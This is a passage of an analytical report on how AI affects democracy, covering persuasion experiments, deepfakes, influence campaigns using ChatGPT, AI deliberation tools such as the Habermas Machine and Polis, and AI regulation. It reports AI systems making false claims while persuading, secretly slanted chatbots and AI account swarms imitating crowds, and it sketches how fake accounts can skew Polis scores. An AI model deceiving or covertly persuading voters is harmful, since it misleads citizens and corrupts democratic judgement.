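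Trust also depends on being able to catch cheating. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could catch it because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Their argument is less convincing now that companies build their strongest models partly to sell to ordinary customers.

Democracies might also lose some of the protection they get from one another. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026) argues that countries cooperate under common rules largely because they gain from trade, much as rulers share power with workers they need. Trade normally benefits even a country that is better at making everything, because its workers and machines are limited, so it gains by using them where its lead is greatest and buying other goods from abroad. If one country could cheaply build as many capable machines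 as it wanted, it would gain much less from trade and have less reason to follow common rules.

No country is close to being able to do without foreign partners. The United States leads in AI, but the most advanced chips still come mainly from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines, which gives Taiwan and the Netherlands some leverage. If that leverage disappeared, small democracies could lose both trade and foreign help in defending their elections. Foreign pressure helped to remove Guyana's governing party after it lost the 2020 election and refused to leave office. A superpower that needed nothing from its partners could still apply such pressure, but it would have less to lose by ignoring a stolen election.

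## Whether citizens will keep forming their own political judgements

Elections protect a democracy only if voters can tell when they are being governed badly. Citizens have long relied on newspapers, parties and better-informed friends for most of what they know about politics, and some now ask chatbots. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can argue with each reader separately for as long as the reader likes, so it might talk people into views they would not otherwise hold. People who let AI do their political thinking might also gradually lose the ability or the desire to do it themselves.

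### How well AI persuades

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, most of them instructed to persuade the participant. People rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted agreement by almost 12 points more, on a 100-point scale, than in a control group. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

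Tailoring arguments to what the AI knew about each person added less than one point. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Instructing the model to supply plenty of facts added more, and so did training it to persuade. In one version of this training, a second model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least twelve at every turn. This method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched an older version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a few large companies won't be the only ones with persuasive AI.

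The methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Instructing GPT-4o to use many facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots persuade equally well whether their claims are true or false, so people can't tell whether a chatbot's claims are true by how convincing they sound.

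*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less. The shifts were around 10 points in similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles in 2025. Roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. In all three countries, chatbots made more false claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate, despite instructions to be truthful.

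People often hold an opinion without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore had AI ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote than by trying to convert opponents. But voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, and the researchers paid everyone to take part.

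### What a few points mean in an election

A shift of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 3.9 percent of people changed their vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump. The effect on an election also depends on how many voters have such a conversation with a chatbot, how much of the shift wears off, and whether the other side has a chatbot too.

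*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterm elections. If the same share of a million voters did so, every chatbot argued for the same candidate, and a tenth of the users switched to her, she would gain 8,000 votes.

| Stage | Voters |
|---|---|
| Whole electorate | 1,000,000 |
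| Use a chatbot for election information | 80,000 |
| Switch to the favoured candidate | 8,000 |
| Still with her a month later, if a third of the effect lasts | about 2,700 |

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by about 5,300 votes, or half a percentage point. A half-point shift would have reversed the 2020 presidential result in Georgia, which Joe Biden won by about a quarter of a point, but most elections are not that close.

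Real chatbots don't all support the same candidate, and few people want a chatbot to argue with them. The political scientist Jonathan Nagler found that people ask chatbots for political facts, such as the date of an election, far more often than for judgements, according to Bode and Groome. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited in a field experiment published that November.

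That experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested what a company could achieve by secretly slanting a chatbot that people use for everyday tasks. The researchers built their own chatbot service, which 3,160 registered voters in three American states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

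The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of secret persuasion. If the question had been a ballot proposal for payments of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent of votes. Secret persuasion would have shifted 1 percent, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The slanted chatbot had few chances to mention the subject. After five weeks only a third of users had come across it, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested economic topics for discussion. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it. The mentions were short and had little effect, and people who received more of them were no more persuaded. Users also rated the slanted chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it to a friend.

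The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect within minutes. If that effect faded as fast as those in the British experiments, about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, roughly four times the effect of the secret persuasion. A company could also slant a model through training or its choice of sources, either of which might work better than the written instructions in the experiment. But the results make it unlikely that a company could swing most elections by secretly adding a paragraph to its chatbot's instructions.

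### When AI corrects people and informs them

AI can also correct false beliefs by finding relevant facts quickly. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. An AI model then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine such trials in which the average reduction in belief was 0.45 standard deviations.

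The AI in Costello's study persuaded people of something true because researchers had told it to. Someone with other aims could use the same method to promote a conspiracy theory. So the more important question is how well people learn from AI when nobody has told it to persuade them.

In 2025, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues ran trials in which 2,858 people in Britain researched political issues, some with an AI model and others with an ordinary web search. The two methods were about equally effective at increasing belief in true statements and reducing belief in false ones. So AI seems to inform people as well as the web searches it is replacing, though the trials measured knowledge of particular facts rather than the ability to weigh them.

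How much people learn about politics from AI depends partly on the people themselves. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with AI, concludes that users' engagement and confidence matter more than the quality of the AI's explanations. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Most users agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterwards (a typical rating was 5 out of 7). But these gains were self-reported, and people who already liked AI reported the largest ones.

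Chatbots also make mistakes about voting itself. Bode and Groome report that 92 to 95 percent of answers about who can vote, and when, where and how to do it, were mostly right. If a million voters each asked one such question, between 50,000 and 80,000 would get a wrong answer. Chatbots were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so these errors could affect citizens who ask in Spanish more than others.

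### Fake crowds, fake videos and foreign campaigns

A campaign that can't persuade voters individually could try to make an unpopular view look common. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that work together and imitate how people behave in groups. A swarm could be harder to spot than a thousand accounts posting the same sentence, because it could give each account its own history and style and have some of them disagree. It could also adjust its messages to what real users believe. Schroeder and colleagues add that the effect of swarms is not yet settled.

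There were many fakes in recent elections, but there is little sign that they changed results. According to PolitiFact, AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation during the 2024 American election, and most deceivers still used older methods such as misleading captions and staged photographs. Campaigns were also wary of a backlash against AI.

By 2026 campaigns were much less cautious. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and that 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often shown in *deepfakes* (realistic fake videos or recordings of a person), won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters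 but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that the ads failed. That seems broadly right, but nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes, and Republicans lost races across the country that year.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes both. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media attracted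 little attention.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI found that stories placed in established outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts. This fits what KQED quoted OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo as saying in 2024, that AI helps such groups produce more material and better translations, but they still struggle to get it in front of people in a credible way.

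These cases are reassuring, but they include only the campaigns that investigators caught. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so a careful government could avoid its notice by running a freely available model on its own computers. A successful swarm would also be harder to find than a failed one. The evidence therefore shows that cheap AI content has not been enough to sway elections, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone has used AI more skilfully.

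Fakes can do harm even if few people believe them. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real. A politician filmed taking a bribe could then call the video a fake. A voter who asked a chatbot to check might get little help. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports finding with colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, that popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

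### Slanted answers and identical answers

AI can also influence people without anyone planning it. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge how 24 AI models answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, participants saw less slant. An answer that seems slanted isn't necessarily wrong, because the evidence on a question may favour one side. But people who think a chatbot is biased against their side may ignore its corrections as well as its opinions.

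A slant in AI responses could reach many more people through everyday help than through political argument. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, in real conversations, 89.5 percent of users' political messages involved finding information, writing or working with documents. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that favoured one answer. Those who had this assistant were more likely to argue for its view and to report holding it afterwards. Velez and colleagues found a similar effect when they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 three weeks later. Both tasks kept people's attention on the subject. Velez and colleagues also secretly tried to promote or criticise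 basic income, but those attempts did not keep people's attention on it.

Even a neutral AI could weaken the public's judgement if everyone relied on it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed why a crowd can be wiser than its members. Suppose 1,001 voters face a question with a right answer, and each has a 55 percent chance of getting it right independently of the others. The majority will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. Now suppose they all ask the same AI, which is right 80 percent of the time, and vote as it advises. Each voter is more likely to be right than before, but the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

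The gap would be smaller in practice, because real voters have never been independent in Condorcet's sense (they share newspapers, parties and neighbours) and many political questions have no right answer. It would also shrink if voters used several models that made different mistakes, or combined the AI's answer with what they knew from their own lives, such as what a carer learns about housing benefit rules when she loses her benefit.

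### Whether people keep the skill

Research on other kinds of work suggests that people can lose a skill when AI does part of it for them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised with an ordinary one solved 48 percent more practice problems but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22 percent of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

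Neither study involved politics, and most people have never practised political judgement as regularly as a doctor examines patients. A citizen who used to vote by habit has little skill to lose, and might gain some from talking to a chatbot. The risk is greater for people who do the detailed work of politics, such as local journalists, party members and campaigners. They learn to question budgets by struggling through several. If AI does this for them from the start, fewer people may be able to tell when its account of a budget is wrong, even if the country still has plenty of political opinions. Similarly, the officials who stopped reading benefit applications lost their ability to check the AI.

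Work also teaches political skills. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady showed that Americans who run meetings, write letters and give presentations at work are more active in politics. This may be partly because confident people get such jobs in the first place. Churches and voluntary groups teach the same skills, but many people learn them only at work.

### Politics without work

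The classic study of people who lost their jobs took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that about three-quarters of its families had no one working. The villagers had far more time to read and take part in politics, but they did less of both. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging. Subscriptions to the Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60 percent, despite a discount for the unemployed.

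Marienthal was also poor, and its people had lost work that most people elsewhere still had. Later research has found less consistent effects. Patrick Emmenegger, Paul Marx and Dominik Schraff followed Germans over many years and found that unemployment in early adulthood reduced political interest for a long time, but had little effect on older people. Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky found that Americans vote more when unemployment in their area is high, perhaps because it worries people who still have jobs.

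The example of pensioners suggests that people can do without work and remain politically active. About 75 percent of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with 48 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Pensioners have secure incomes, an accepted place in society and decades of experience. Income alone doesn't seem to keep people politically active. In an American trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, the money had little or no effect on their political participation.

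Automation might therefore do least harm to the political habits of people who are already middle-aged. The Germans who were unemployed when young are a more worrying precedent for a generation that never gets a first job. If nobody expected to work, not working would be less shameful, and other institutions might take over what workplaces now teach. No existing study can show whether they would, because unemployed people have always lived among people with jobs.

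### Enlightened understanding

AI can bring a democracy closer to Dahl's third criterion mainly by saving citizens time. With a chatbot, a resident of the coastal town could now work through the engineers' report on the sea wall in an evening, question its assumptions and ask what other towns have done. But if a building company has instructed the chatbot to promote the wall, she may come away with more false beliefs even though she feels better informed.

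She would struggle to discover this herself, but others could do it for her. Velez and colleagues point out that secret persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions every week and notice when its answers changed. This would work less well if the chatbot remembered its users and gave each one different answers. Auditors would then need real conversations, which residents could donate. Access to several competing chatbots would also help, provided their makers had not all trained them on the same material.

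How a chatbot answers matters as well as whether it is honest. In Bastani's experiment, another group of students used a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and they did about as well in the exam as students who had never used AI. A political chatbot could similarly ask the resident what she thinks the wall should protect before it offers an opinion, and then give her the best case against her view. She might find this tiresome after a day's work and switch to a chatbot that just tells her how to vote. That would still meet Dahl's criterion, which requires only that she have the chance to learn, but the town's decision would depend much more on the people who wrote the chatbot's instructions.

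## Whether AI improves deliberation and government in practice

A resident who has used a chatbot to work through the engineers' report on the sea wall still has to reach a decision with her neighbours. Optimists expect AI to help with that too, and researchers and governments have tested some of their proposals.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test is Google DeepMind's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which reports experiments with 5,734 British adults using an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. The system takes in each side's views privately, then proposes a statement that everyone might accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people arguing under fair conditions would come to agree.

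Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words on average. One language model used these opinions to write many candidate statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, and the system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes. Members then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes.

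The count compares statements in pairs. Suppose two of five people rank three statements in the order X, Y, Z, two rank them Z, Y, X, and the fifth ranks them Y, X, Z. Only one person puts Y first, but Y beats both X and Z by three votes to two, so Y wins. If no statement beats all the others, the Schulze method picks the winner based on the margins of victory. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

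In 75 groups, a sixth participant acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for good statements. The other five preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. These mediators were not professionals and had no chance to revise their work, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a skilled mediator. But the machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

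Discussion through the machine also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues found that the majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about 8 percentage points. A group split 60 to 40 would move to 64 to 36, so only about four people in 100 changed sides. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members just read one another's opinions. After the machine received the criticisms, it gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group, but participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

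Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the machine's design overvalues it, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an objection that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of their remaining disagreement. That is a good defence of the statement, but a fair record doesn't settle a decision such as whether a town should build a sea wall.

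The system also cannot check facts. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no experts, so it is hard to tell whether those who changed their minds were better informed afterwards.

Later trials have given AI smaller roles. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) had some participants think through their views with a chatbot before meeting in groups of three. The chatbot asked questions without pushing an opinion. Across 391 groups, discussions that followed this preparation scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than discussions with no preparation, which would put a typical group prepared by the chatbot ahead of about 62 percent of unprepared groups.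 Thinking alone without a chatbot helped much less. The benefit was largest where members disagreed, which is where a democracy most needs it, but the groups did not have to make any decisions.

### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis, the tool that Audrey Tang and Glen Weyl recommend, takes less effort because people only vote on one another's short statements. In this invented consultation on ride-hailing apps, a plus means agreement and a minus means disagreement.

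| | No taxi licence needed | Ban the apps | Insure all passengers | Cap fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | + | − | + | + |
| Bo | + | − | + | + |
| Cai | + | − | + | + |
| Dee | + | − | − | + |
| Eva | − | + | + | − |
| Finn | − | + | + | + |
| **Total who agree** | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| **Score across groups** | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Polis places people who vote alike close together on a map and then looks for clusters. Any two of Ana, Bo, Cai and Dee differ on at most one statement, and so do Eva and Finn, but each of the first four differs from both Eva and Finn on at least two. The software therefore finds two groups, without using the fact that Eva and Finn drive taxis.

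Polis scores a statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, as in the sea-wall example. Before multiplying, it adds one imaginary vote for and one against in each group, so that a handful of people can't push a score to zero. On insurance, three of the first four agree, which becomes 4/6, and both drivers agree, which becomes 3/4, so the score is 0.50. The fare cap has as many supporters but scores lower because the drivers disagree about it. Instructions for a real consultation in Taiwan, *UberX 自用車載客*, likewise explained that the system looked for views shared across groups and was not a headcount.

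### What changed in Taiwan

That consultation, in 2015, was the first test of vTaiwan, a process that civic-minded programmers built at the government's request after mass protests. MIT Technology Review describes how participants split into two camps over Uber and then found seven statements that both camps could support. In December 2016 Taiwan's legislature sharply raised the penalties for running an unlicensed transport business, according to Taipei Times (2016). A commentary in Taipei Times (2019) cited the penalties as proof of what government and the taxi industry could do together. People who want fair rules for everyone could also support tougher penalties, so it is hard to tell whether legislators were following the consultation or the taxi drivers.

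In a second case, about 450 people began discussing online alcohol sales in March 2016, an issue that had been stuck for years. They proposed card payment and collection at convenience stores to keep children from buying alcohol. By late April the government had put their ideas into a draft bill, as Eye on Taiwan's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* recounts.

The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* credits vTaiwan with involving more than 200,000 people in 26 pieces of national legislation. It also quotes a co-creator, the former legislator Jason Hsu, who said that nobody had used vTaiwan for a major decision since 2018. He said legislators didn't take it seriously because the government didn't have to adopt its recommendations. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* adds that the pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings and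 that the work demanded a lot from volunteers. According to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, volunteers still run vTaiwan, now without direct government support.

Taiwan tried again in March 2024 with an online assembly on false information, deepfakes and the duties of large platforms. Tang, then digital minister, says that AI only facilitated, and that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. By Tang's account, more than 85 percent were happy with the final package and the rest could accept it. A fraud law binding online advertising platforms, among others, took effect on 31 July. Tang reports that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94 percent within a year.

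This is the best example so far of AI-assisted deliberation changing a law, but the assembly's share of the credit is uncertain. The government promised only that the results would be "important references" for policy, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*. Taipei Times (2024) reported public anger about scams, and the bills also included long prison sentences and new police powers that had little to do with the assembly's questions. The government might well have acted without the assembly. Enforcement probably did more than discussion to reduce scam advertisements. By August 2025 the government had fined Meta, which owns Facebook, a total of NT$16 million (about US$533,000) under the law, according to Taipei Times (2025).

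### A list that leaves nobody out

The Habermas Machine gives a group one statement, which may reflect little of what a minority thinks. Sara Fish, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed *generative social choice*, a method that produces a short list of statements and guarantees that every large enough group is fairly represented.

Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20. The method guarantees that no 20 people would all rate a missing statement 5 or higher while all rating the statements they were given below 5, and the same holds for any other cutoff. To achieve this, a language model looks for the statement that some 20 people would support most strongly. The method assigns it to them, sets them aside and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

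The proof assumes that the model can find the best statement and predict everyone's ratings correctly, which no model does perfectly. So Fish and colleagues also tested the method on a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 participants, 93 felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements. The method may do worse on abortion or immigration, which are more divisive than chatbot settings. Summerfield and colleagues think that guarantees of this kind could ease the worry that AI summaries leave out or distort what people said. But the guarantees don't cover what to do when the five statements conflict.

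### AI that votes for people

Both methods predict what people would think of a statement. A bolder proposal is to have AI predict how people would vote and count those predictions as votes.

Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes. The models correctly predicted between 69 and 76 percent of the choices they had not seen, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

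Errors in predicting votes matter more when they fall unevenly on the two sides than when they are random. Suppose 10,000 residents favour a sea wall by 52 to 48 percent. If an AI predicts votes on both sides with 75 percent accuracy, it should still count about 5,100 in favour. But if it is right about 80 percent of opponents and only 70 percent of supporters, it will count about 4,600, and the proposal will be rejected. This is a realistic danger, because the Brazilian models predicted liberal and university-educated participants better than others.

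Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) put such agents into public use in *Habermolt*. Each agent interviews its owner, then joins online deliberations while the owner is away. The opinions that agents wrote on their own were noticeably more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the owner on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes about their owners did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents' opinions partly reflected the language model's usual answer.

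Owners could correct anything an agent had written, and a weekly email showed them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. This oversight makes the agent more like a representative and less like a forecast. Even a perfect forecast would have a legitimacy problem. A resident who votes can be held to the result because she took part in it. If a machine guesses her vote instead, she hasn't taken part, and she might have changed her mind before voting. Forecasts seem safer for finding residents a plan has overlooked, so that someone can ask them.

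### Watching officials and running services

Rosie, the Brazilian program that checks legislators' expense claims, flags meals that cost far too much and same-day purchases in places too far apart for one person to reach. In early 2017 the volunteers behind it reported 629 suspicious claims by 216 deputies to the lower house of Congress. The sums were small, about 379,000 reais in total, or roughly 600 reais per claim. But no group of volunteers could have read every receipt by hand, so Rosie made possible a kind of oversight that had hardly existed.

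Governments use similar tools on citizens. David Altman's essay *The AI Democracy Dilemma* counts at least 117 algorithmic systems in Chile's public agencies, including some that determine who gets priority healthcare or the last free place at a school.

In 2020, Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest people but had no register of who they were. Emily Aiken and colleagues helped it find poor districts from satellite images and poor people from patterns in their phone use. They estimate that this wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the regional schemes the government had been considering. A full register would have done better still. V-Dem does not classify Togo as a democracy, so better services there can also strengthen rulers whom voters can't remove.

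Australia's "Robodebt" scheme did great harm with technology far simpler than advanced AI. From 2015 the government compared people's benefits with their yearly earnings and assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Someone who made A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months when she was rightly claiming benefits. The government wrongly demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and left it to them to prove that they owed nothing. The courts and a public inquiry eventually condemned the scheme, but it had run for more than four years. A cleverer system would have made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes would have been just as hard to correct if the victims still had to disprove them.

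### Ballot initiatives without the effort

In many places, citizens can force a public vote by collecting signatures. David Altman sees this as a safety valve, because people with a grievance can campaign for a vote instead of rioting. He argues that it works only if the public has time to weigh the proposal and unions, charities and local groups can answer it. He worries that AI will remove the work that used to slow petitions down, and that crowds of invented supporters will drown out these groups.

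He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI-run campaign gets a mass deportation law onto the ballot within days, and 58 percent of voters approve it. To prevent this, he proposes labeling AI-made political material, punishing fake grassroots campaigns, funding public fact-checking tools, and requiring a waiting period between the petition and the vote.

His story is invented, and the real cases of hasty voting he mentions, in Qatar in 2024 and Hungary in 2025, were the work of governments, not citizens with petitions. He also expects messages tailored to each voter to be far more persuasive than ordinary ones, but in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring added less than a point.

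Another reply is that campaigns with money could already pay others to do much of the work. Campaigns in California have long paid people to collect signatures. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and it passed with almost 59 percent of the vote. If AI makes drafting and organising cheap, the drivers gain more than the companies, which could always afford lawyers. Altman would answer that the companies can buy more AI than the drivers can.

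Switzerland's experience supports Altman's waiting period. Campaigners there have 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures, and the vote often comes years later, after the government and parliament have responded. Voters have rejected about nine in ten initiatives. AI could fill the petition in a week, but the wait for a vote would be just as long. Labels look weaker, as Altman accepts, because some AI models can already remove the hidden marks they depend on.

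### From recommendations to decisions

Few of these trials were tied to a decision. Neither the Habermas Machine's statements nor the five statements about chatbots were binding. In 2025 nearly 8,000 people around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on Polis about the area's future. AI helped to summarise the results, but officials were free to ignore the results. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to shape its systems. In their review of the programme, *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) suggest that better forms of participation may have to come from outside the technology industry.

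Public deliberation often failed to change policy even before AI was involved. Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, looks back on more than thirty years of deliberative projects and finds that excellent ones often produce recommendations that "quietly go nowhere", while more modest ones sometimes change policy. Ireland's assembly on abortion, which used no AI, led to constitutional change because parliament took up its recommendation and put the question to a binding referendum. In that 2018 vote, 66 percent supported changing the constitution.

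AI has also been used in lawmaking with less deliberation. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only after the vote that ChatGPT had written it.

### When organised interests use the same tools

When governments create more ways for the public to comment, lobbyists can use them too. In 2017 the American telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million of them, and one student who opposed the repeal had generated 7.7 million more, both without needing a language model. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent American state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written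 by AI and others by people. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower.

Polis is harder to flood with sheer numbers, but people can distort its results by impersonating a small group. Suppose 10,000 passengers and 100 taxi drivers vote on compulsory insurance, and 90 percent of each group agree. A company that opposes the idea creates 200 false accounts that vote like drivers on everything else and against insurance. Overall support falls only from 90 to 88 percent, but support among the apparent drivers drops to 30 percent. The score across groups, which multiplies the two groups' support, falls from 0.81 to 0.27. Because this score protects small groups by giving them the same weight as large ones, a few false accounts can change it substantially, so a consultation like this needs to check who is voting.

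Choosing people by lot keeps out false accounts, but it doesn't fully keep out organised groups. For Taiwan's 2024 assembly, organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, according to Participedia. If members of an association had held 1 percent of those numbers, and half of them had replied at the association's request, they would have sent 1,000 replies, against about 1,740 from everyone else. Organisers can correct for age or region when they make the final selection, but they may not know that the association exists, and so can't correct for membership in it. Compulsory service, as on a jury, would remove most of the group's advantage, but it would require a law.

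## Whether elected governments can steer the companies that build AI

A few companies make some of the most important decisions about AI without public consultation, including how capable their systems become, how quickly, and with what safeguards. Citizens control the agenda, in Dahl's sense, only if they can bring such questions up for decision. Democracies have been writing AI laws since 2021, long enough to see how far citizens can do this through their governments.

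### Laws and models on one calendar

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law that democracies have passed. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. The last rules will apply in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The table compares this law and two American ones with the models OpenAI offered at the time.

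| Law | Proposed | OpenAI's models then | Fully in effect | OpenAI's models by then | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | GPT-3 | August 2028 | Unknown | 7 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | GPT-4 | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | GPT-4 | January 2027 | GPT-6 or later | 1 year 10 months |

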